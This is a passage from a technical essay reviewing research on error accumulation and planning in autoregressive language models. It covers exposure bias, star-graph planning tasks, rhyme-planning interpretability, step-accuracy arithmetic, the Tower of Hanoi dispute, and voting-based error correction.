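*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures the benefit directly in an autoregressive model of financial-market messages. When the model generated 500 messages in a row, its divergence from real data was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 as in the first 25. Further training with a critic, a second network that evaluates whole sequences, cut the divergence that built up along the way by 26%. More of the original next-step training made no clear difference.

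For language models, much of the evidence comes from coding agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared student models with the expert they had learned to imitate, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the students' working histories and the expert's widened sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and kept growing. To reduce this gap, the researchers let the student start a task, had the expert take over at a random turn, and trained the student on the expert's part. A student with 32 billion parameters trained this way solved 40.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 36.0% when trained on about the same number of demonstrations performed entirely by the expert.

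When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the student on its own turns, it solved only 31.8%, about the same as before any of this training. Training a model on its own output doesn't help much unless the training also shows it something better to do.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same benchmark. In its version of DAgger, either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acts at each turn. The teacher acts less often over time but still supplies the right action for every turn. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

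| Further training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The poor result for reinforcement learning means little, because it used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods used 2,338. On-policy distillation barely beat imitation for the smaller student. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak student's early attempts go so badly that the teacher is left commenting on hopeless situations. They also measured how far the smaller student's predictions diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell at first and then rose, while with DAgger it stayed low and ended about 20% lower.

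LeCun is right that a model can drift when it learns only from other people's text, and that more of the same training may not help. But the networks in these comparisons all generate output one element at a time, and their drift still varies with how developers train them, which makes it hard to blame sequential generation itself. The measured reductions are modest so far, at about a fifth to a quarter, and they come from market data and a small coding model, so they provide little evidence of how much drift remains in the leading systems.

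## Whether predicting one token at a time can produce planning

Another complaint about autoregressive models is that they never plan their answers. This is separate from exposure bias, which affects how well a model carries out an answer it has started. The network does a fixed amount of computation before each token and commits to that token before looking ahead. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a growing belief that such a model is merely an "improv artist", while people imagine and revise plans before acting on them.

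Predicting one token at a time doesn't by itself rule out planning, since the autoregressive factorisation can represent carefully planned texts as well as any others. A real model could still fail to plan, either because it can't do enough computation before a token or because its training never leads it to do the right computation.

### How much a model can work out before one token

Some texts are easy to check but very hard to write from left to right. Suppose every text is a logical formula followed by values that make it true. For "(A or not B) and (B or C)", the values "A true, B true, C false" work, as anyone can confirm in seconds. But to write the first value, a model must determine whether any solution has A true. Determining this is a form of the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves all long formulas quickly.

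*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses satisfiability to prove that there are distributions no ordinary autoregressive model can fit. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of parameters needed would grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, however much training data the model had.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and it doesn't show that language models in particular are unintelligent, since people can't reliably solve large satisfiability problems either. A different design doesn't remove the difficulty. A model that scores whole texts can easily tell valid ones from invalid ones, but as Lin and colleagues note, it can't sample efficiently, so it has trouble producing a valid text.

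Much easier problems are also too hard for a transformer that has to answer immediately. Information passes through a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this confines the model to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. If standard conjectures hold, TC⁰ excludes checking whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets, and tracking the state of some simple machines through a long series of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results still point to the same limit. This limit makes LeCun's complaint about constant computation per token precise.

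### What writing out the steps adds

The limit changes when a model writes intermediate tokens, because each one serves as memory by becoming input for the next step. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power this adds for an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not the street-network problem |
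| About n | Any finite-state machine, such as a turnstile or a simple pattern matcher |
| About n² | Whether a route exists in the street network |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. The extra power comes from feeding the model's output back into it, which is the feature critics of autoregressive generation object to.

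The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The construction also relies on an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network. And a polynomial number of steps can be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a big transformer for that many steps is probably impractical.

Whether training can find such parameters is the subject of Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. He considered a very weak model, a linear predictor, which just adds up weighted inputs and picks the token with the highest total. On its own it can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. But it can if it writes one intermediate token c first:

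c = 1 if a + b > 1.5, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2c > 0.5, otherwise 0

Each line is a simple weighted sum, but together they compute something that no single weighted sum can. Malach proved more generally that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a dataset of worked solutions from which a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. In an experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers learned from worked examples to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

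Malach's theorem assumes a dataset that spells out every step of the computation, so somebody must already know the method and write it down. Malach acknowledges that this is often impractical. The theorem shows that neither sequential generation nor next-token prediction prevents a model from learning a complicated computation, but human text often leaves out the intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for them.

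### Multiplication as a test in 2023

Sceptics also often used multiplication as an example. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps produced the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen before, and that having to work sequentially was a fundamental problem that step-by-step solutions could not fix.

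This doesn't contradict Malach, who showed that a network could learn to multiply numbers of a given length but made no claim about longer ones. But current models are evidence against the stronger conclusion. They can reason at length or pass the multiplication to a program, and their proofs of open problems take far more dependent steps than multiplying three-digit numbers. The accuracy figures from 2023 are out of date, but the narrower finding, that a network trained on short calculations may not have learned a method that works for long ones, is still a useful warning about what training on examples achieves.

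### A simple planning task that training misses

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that next-token training can fail even when the solution is simple and the data are plentiful. Imagine a star-shaped network with several arms leading out from a centre. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one arm. The model must write the path between them. With two arms, the prompt might contain these connections:

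7→1, 5→8, 2→9, 3→7, 5→3, 8→2

The start is 5 and the goal is 1, so the correct answer is 5, 3, 7, 1. Going backwards from the goal is easy because only one connection leads into each point. When the model goes forwards, only the first step is hard, the choice between 3 and 8. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal before writing anything.

During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 3 to predict 7, and the one that starts at 7 to predict 1. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, predicting these tokens no longer trains it to trace the path backwards.

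That leaves the first step as the only source of a useful training signal, and this signal is hard to learn from. The network has to chain several lookups correctly, and if any of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one combination in 10,000 would reduce the loss, so the network couldn't improve gradually by getting some of the lookups right.

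They trained several models on 200,000 examples each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, got completely right.

| Arms, points per path | Guessing | Standard training | Correct prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 points | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 points | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
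| 5 arms, 5 points | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 points | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 points | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the model guessed which arm to take. When the experimenters forced it to take a random first step, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, except in the 20-arm case. A smaller transformer given the correct first step almost always finished the path, even one of 40 points. Errors therefore did not build up along the path, so LeCun's formula doesn't explain the failure. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed the same way.

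The last two columns show the results of two changes to the training. In the first, they replaced the correct earlier tokens with dummy tokens, which removed the shortcut because the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large then solved three of the five cases, learning the points near the goal first, but smaller networks trained from scratch mostly couldn't learn the task this way. In the second, the model wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, and nearly every network succeeded.

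Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training rather than sequential generation. The reversed version works with the same next-token loss and the same token-by-token output. This suggests, more specifically, that the training fails when the text gives a decision before the reasoning behind it. Writing the path backwards in effect puts the reasoning first, much as a chain of thought does.

A lot of human writing puts a decision before the reasons for it. A proof, for example, may begin with a clever choice whose purpose becomes clear only at the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve a plot from the backstory on the page but not to plan that backstory in advance, and so would write arbitrary twists. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

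*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the failure, again at the level of guessing. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead larger models can look. They asked only for the first step, with no written reasoning, and made the arms longer until each model failed. A small transformer succeeded with arms of three points beyond the centre but not four. This fits the earlier result, since the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan used had four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt, reached seven. These are generous estimates, because Xu and colleagues counted any score detectably above guessing as a success.

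The main obstacle seems to be finding the method. Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing, but models trained on five could handle arms of up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when the training mixed easy and hard problems. When they trained models to write out the backward search before answering, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 parameter updates, compared with the few steps that models can look ahead on this task without writing.

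### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic found direct evidence of silent planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They wanted to know whether it had picked that word in advance or only when it reached the end of the line.

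The researchers broke the network's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The words before it also changed so that the sentence still made sense.

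Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a later word and shaped the earlier ones to suit it, which refutes the claim that a model generating one token at a time can only react. But the plan covered fewer than a dozen words in a very familiar form, and the researchers found planning features in only about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other poems or their method had missed the features. The model had also received further training after next-token prediction, so the experiment doesn't show which stage taught it to plan.

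Next-token prediction could teach a model to plan, because people plan what they write and their plans affect the earlier words. A model that anticipates the later words can therefore predict the earlier ones better and get a lower loss. In a comment on the forum post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gives the example of answering "An astronomer" to a question about who studies the stars. To predict "An" rather than "A", the model has to predict that the next word will begin with a vowel.

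Results from other models are more mixed. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in bigger models. But when they altered that activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, cites multi-word concepts inside transformers as evidence that the models are actively planning ahead. Ma and Rui's results suggest that such evidence is not enough, because a model can contain information about a later word without using it. Researchers also need to show that changing the supposed plan changes the text.

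### Changing the training or the way of writing

If next-token training encourages shortcuts, one remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens at once. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict the second, third and later tokens from the same prefix, and the loss averages over all of them. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these layers only in training, and their models still generated answers one token at a time.

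On a star-shaped graph with two arms and five points per path, a model trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data was added. Training it to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. There is also a proof of why this works in a simplified network. On a path of three points, the extra output has to predict the goal, which trains the first layer to find it. The second layer can then look up the point that leads there. The network learns to reason backwards from the goal, although it still generates its output in the same way.

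The benefit varies a lot by task. With the outputs extended to seven tokens, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% on small satisfiability problems, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction with four output layers failed on a star graph with five arms and paths of length five, while a model trained to predict the order in which later tokens would appear solved it perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token objectives made models significantly worse at predicting the next token. Still, leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 have adopted multi-token prediction, so developers can improve the objective without giving up autoregressive generation.

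Text diffusion models don't have to generate text from left to right. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) proposes them for reasoning and planning, partly because some tokens are especially hard to learn in that order. A diffusion model could in principle fill in the point next to the goal first and then work back to the centre. But each pass through its network also has a fixed depth, so a model that fills in a long answer in a few passes may do less computation than one that writes it token by token. On broader tests, the freedom to choose the order has not yet given diffusion models an advantage, as LLaDA and DiffusionGemma showed.

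LeCun prefers energy-based models, which give each whole answer a single number, called its energy, that is low for good answers. To respond, the system searches for an answer with low energy, so it can compare complete answers before committing to any part of one. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which LeCun co-wrote, compares this to chess, where a program explores part of the tree of possible moves because it can't examine all of them.

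The difficulty is the number of possible answers. Turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over all of them. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of T tokens, that sum has Vᵀ terms (Miranda, 2026, *Why Energy-Based Models?*), while an autoregressive model needs only about V · T. For ten tokens from DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,000, that is about 10⁵⁴ terms, compared with 2.6 million. A system that only has to rank two answers can skip the sum, but it still has to find good candidates among all the possible answers.

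Miranda leaves open whether energy-based models make fewer errors than autoregressive ones for the same computing budget. For his first project, he plans to convert an existing language model so that it keeps what it has already learned. He also points out that the proof checker Lean is in effect a hand-built energy function that assigns zero energy to a valid proof and infinite energy to an invalid one. An autoregressive model that writes candidate proofs until Lean accepts one is therefore already doing a simple kind of energy-based search.

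## Step accuracy when the plan is already given

A model that fails at a long task may have chosen a bad plan or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests only for the second kind of failure by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is in a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model receives one word from a sequence that serves as the plan, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "river" is −15, the correct totals after "apple" and then "river" are 40 and 25.

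Step accuracy in this test is the share of turns in which the model updates the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

### What a small gain in step accuracy is worth

If step accuracy is always p and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of H correct steps in a row is pᴴ. This is LeCun's formula with p = 1 − e. Setting it equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms, as for the half-life, gives

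H = ln s / ln p

With s = 50%, a model with 98% step accuracy can complete 34 steps, and one with 99% can complete 69. A single-step test would barely distinguish the two. The table gives the step accuracy a model needs for a 50% chance of success at each length.

| Steps | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91.7% | |
| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
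| 64 | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 256 | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

Each doubling of the length of task that a model can finish takes about half the improvement in step accuracy that the previous doubling took. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while task length keeps doubling, as the evaluation group METR has observed for software tasks. The formula that LeCun treats as a ceiling also predicts this growth.

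A 50% chance of success is a low standard. A model with 99% step accuracy can complete 69 steps with 50% reliability, but only 22 steps with 80% reliability and one step with 99% reliability.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues first had models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Falling to 50% by turn 15 implies an average step accuracy of about 95.5%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

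The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. They seem to have trouble keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and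 Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

We would expect self-conditioning from exposure bias, because the most plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Like exposure bias, it hinders recovery but cannot cause the first mistake, so it does not explain why task accuracy fell so quickly. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three AI agent benchmarks by hand and roughly estimated that between 20% and 48% showed a similar pattern of repeated mistakes.

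A wrong value can also persist without causing any new errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger in which the model had to number each record. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. Each later step correctly added one, so step accuracy would have been perfect even though every number was wrong. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

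### What written reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models. In this mode, a model trained with reinforcement learning writes a chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success rather than plausible continuation. Another is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Models without thinking lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped much less. Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made new mistakes while checking.

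But thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 65% to 41%, and that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18%. Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on these problems and about six on a set from 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro lost none on the 2024 problems and about four on the 2025 set. In an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare solutions exactly, the models' new solutions were structurally similar to the wrong ones they had been given. A wrong total is probably easier to ignore than a wrong line of argument, which may explain why thinking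 eliminated the effect of earlier errors only in the running-sum task.

Thinking also greatly increases how much a model can do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table shows results for four leading models from September 2025, all using thinking. The last column gives the error rate implied by the constant-accuracy formula. This rate counts only mistakes that the model did not fix in its reasoning.

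| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Addition is a relatively easy test because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers repeated the test with products of small matrices, where the steps are harder to run in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models again managed far more with it. Newer models still depend on written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best ones reliably track data over only five or six hops without it.

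### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on long tasks comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks, began to fail at seven or eight, and soon scored zero. They did no better when the prompt included the solution method. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

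Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a three-seat boat, yet the scoring counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out the unsolvable cases. Lawsen added that a list of Hanoi moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 or 13 disks, and that models sometimes cut the list short, saying it was getting too long. When he asked for a program instead, several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials.

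The objection about River Crossing is correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out those cases along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit does not explain the main result, because eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Random token choice does not explain it either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved no eight-disk puzzles when it always picked the most likely token and 18% of them when it sampled. Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, not that it can carry out 255 moves by hand.

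That still leaves the question of whether reasoning "collapsed", as Shojaee and colleagues put it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a model whose step accuracy never changes will seem to fail suddenly. At a constant 99%:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

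Later work on newer models has not settled the matter. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They argue that accuracy would fall gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning, and suddenly if they were matching patterns. But they also give the formula behind the table above, which produces a sudden drop without any change in how the model works, so a sudden drop is poor evidence for either explanation.

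### Changing only the length

A clean test of compounding keeps every step equally hard and changes only the number of steps. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi does not quite do this, because the model must also track more disks at every move. Comparing different puzzles is worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong at around the fourth move in River Crossing, so its errors depend on more than the number of moves. The running-sum task used by Sinha and colleagues comes much closer, although the total tends to grow, to a typical size of nearly 600 after 100 turns.

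Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, fixed the Tower of Hanoi at ten disks, supplied a simple rule for each move, and asked for only the first c moves. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on this and seven other repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts in total. Accuracy still fell steeply as c increased, which suggests that small errors were accumulating, not that reasoning had broken down. However, the constant-error formula fitted the data poorly.

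Their own formula assumes that small inaccuracies in how the network weighs earlier tokens add up until they push it to a wrong token. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise level r and the number of plausible directions in which the output can go wrong. With two directions it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate. The noise level is invented, and both curves give 63% at 100 steps.

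| Steps | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy stays high at first, then drops faster than under LeCun's formula, and on very long tasks declines more slowly than an exponential. The formula matched most of the data well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switches methods as the numbers get longer. The slow decline on very long tasks is hard to verify because nearly every answer there is wrong. More important in practice, good results on short tasks can make a model look more reliable on long ones than it is.

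Serval points out that researchers also need to look at the hazard rate, because the share of flawless runs falls with length whether the error rate is constant or rising. In the ledger task, the model also had to flag records it had seen before, and its hazard rate on this rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Part of the rise came from harder questions, since repeats from 150 or 300 steps back could only occur late in a run. When the earlier record was just 5 or 40 steps back, the model got no worse, missing 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But false alarms about new records increased from 1 of 3,860 to 39 of 3,740, so part of the rise came from the longer run.

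Estimates of step accuracy also depend on how researchers count runs that never finish. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard "fingerprint" of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which implies a step accuracy of 99.75%. Another 71 runs produced no answer. Counting them all as failures would lower the figure to 99.2%, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

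Success collapsed when the system removed the model's previous reasoning from the context. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. The Qwen3 thinking models had done well with their earlier reasoning removed, so the effect of keeping old reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task. MD5 would suit a clean test of length, because a longer text adds more rounds of the same kind, but Pai and Xian used only texts that fit in one 64-round block.

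Steps that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method and tested each move separately. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. These hard moves differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

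An average error rate can hide a move that the model always gets wrong. Suppose a model always gets one of 195 moves wrong and the rest right. Its average error rate is 0.5%, which would give it a 37% chance of success if errors were independent and equally likely on every move, but its true chance is zero. Taking a majority vote over several attempts at each move works well if errors are rare and scattered. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system using this method completed a million-step Tower of Hanoi. But on a move that the model usually gets wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

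## How errors are caught and repaired

LeCun's formula applies to a system that never checks its work. MAKER, the system that completed the million-step Tower of Hanoi, runs on a small model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so under the formula its chance of a perfect run would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰. But a model can reread what it has written, a program can compare several attempts, or an outside verifier can test the result. Each of these checks misses different errors.

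### Rereading within a chain of thought

When a model rereads its own reasoning, the network that made a mistake also has to find it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* contains examples of this from August 2026, when a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checkable proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. In one passage, Claude needed the class number of a certain algebra, which is a whole number, and first recalled it as 1. A formula it used as a check gave 5/12, which did not fit, so it tried another method and settled on 2, with some help from another agent that had already suggested 2.

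In a second example, Claude wrongly cancelled a map between curves from both sides of an equation. Such cancelling can fail because different starting values can give the same result. On a clock face, for instance, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. Claude noticed the mistake a few lines later and rearranged the calculation to make it valid. That same evening, a Claude agent found that it had approved a false lemma (an intermediate statement) because of a very similar mistake, but only after another agent objected. Claude chose most of these excerpts itself, so they show that it can correct itself but not how often it does.

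Rereading can also do damage, because a model may "correct" something that was right. Suppose a share e of first drafts is wrong, and rereading repairs a share d of those but spoils a share f of the right ones. It helps only if

e · d > (1 − e) · f

If 20% of first drafts are wrong and rereading fixes half of those, rereading raises accuracy from 80% to 86% when it spoils 5% of the right drafts, but lowers it to 78% when it spoils 15%. When more of the first drafts are right, rereading has to spoil a smaller share of them to improve accuracy.

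Reinforcement learning can teach a model when rereading is worthwhile. Suppose a model rereads in half of its practice attempts. If the attempts with rereading succeed 86% of the time and the others 80%, reinforcing the successful attempts makes rereading slightly more common. If the attempts with rereading succeed only 78% of the time, rereading becomes rarer. But because the score depends only on the final answer, training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It also can't reinforce a correction that the model never makes. The Qwen3 thinking models that were unaffected by their own wrong totals had been trained with reinforcement learning, but so had the reasoning models that did worse after reading a wrong solution.

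### Voting among samples

In self-consistency voting, a program asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common final answer, without examining the reasoning. The method works if right answers agree while wrong ones vary, and it fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

Voting on whole answers is also useless for very long tasks, because hardly any attempt gets every step right. MAKER therefore votes on each move separately. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the program repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

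Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a series in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability differs by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. At p = 0.99, voting has this effect:

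| Lead required (k) | Errors left after voting | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With a lead of four (k = 4), the program needs about four answers per move. For the actual run, the researchers used a lead of three and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning mode. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the formula gives that setup a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The run had no errors.

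This required two conditions that most work doesn't meet. First, the researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt and divided the task into single moves in advance, so the model never had to plan. Second, the right answer had to be the most likely one at every step. If a wrong move has a 60% probability, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the right move's chance of winning from 40% to 23%, and a lead of ten cuts it to under 2%.

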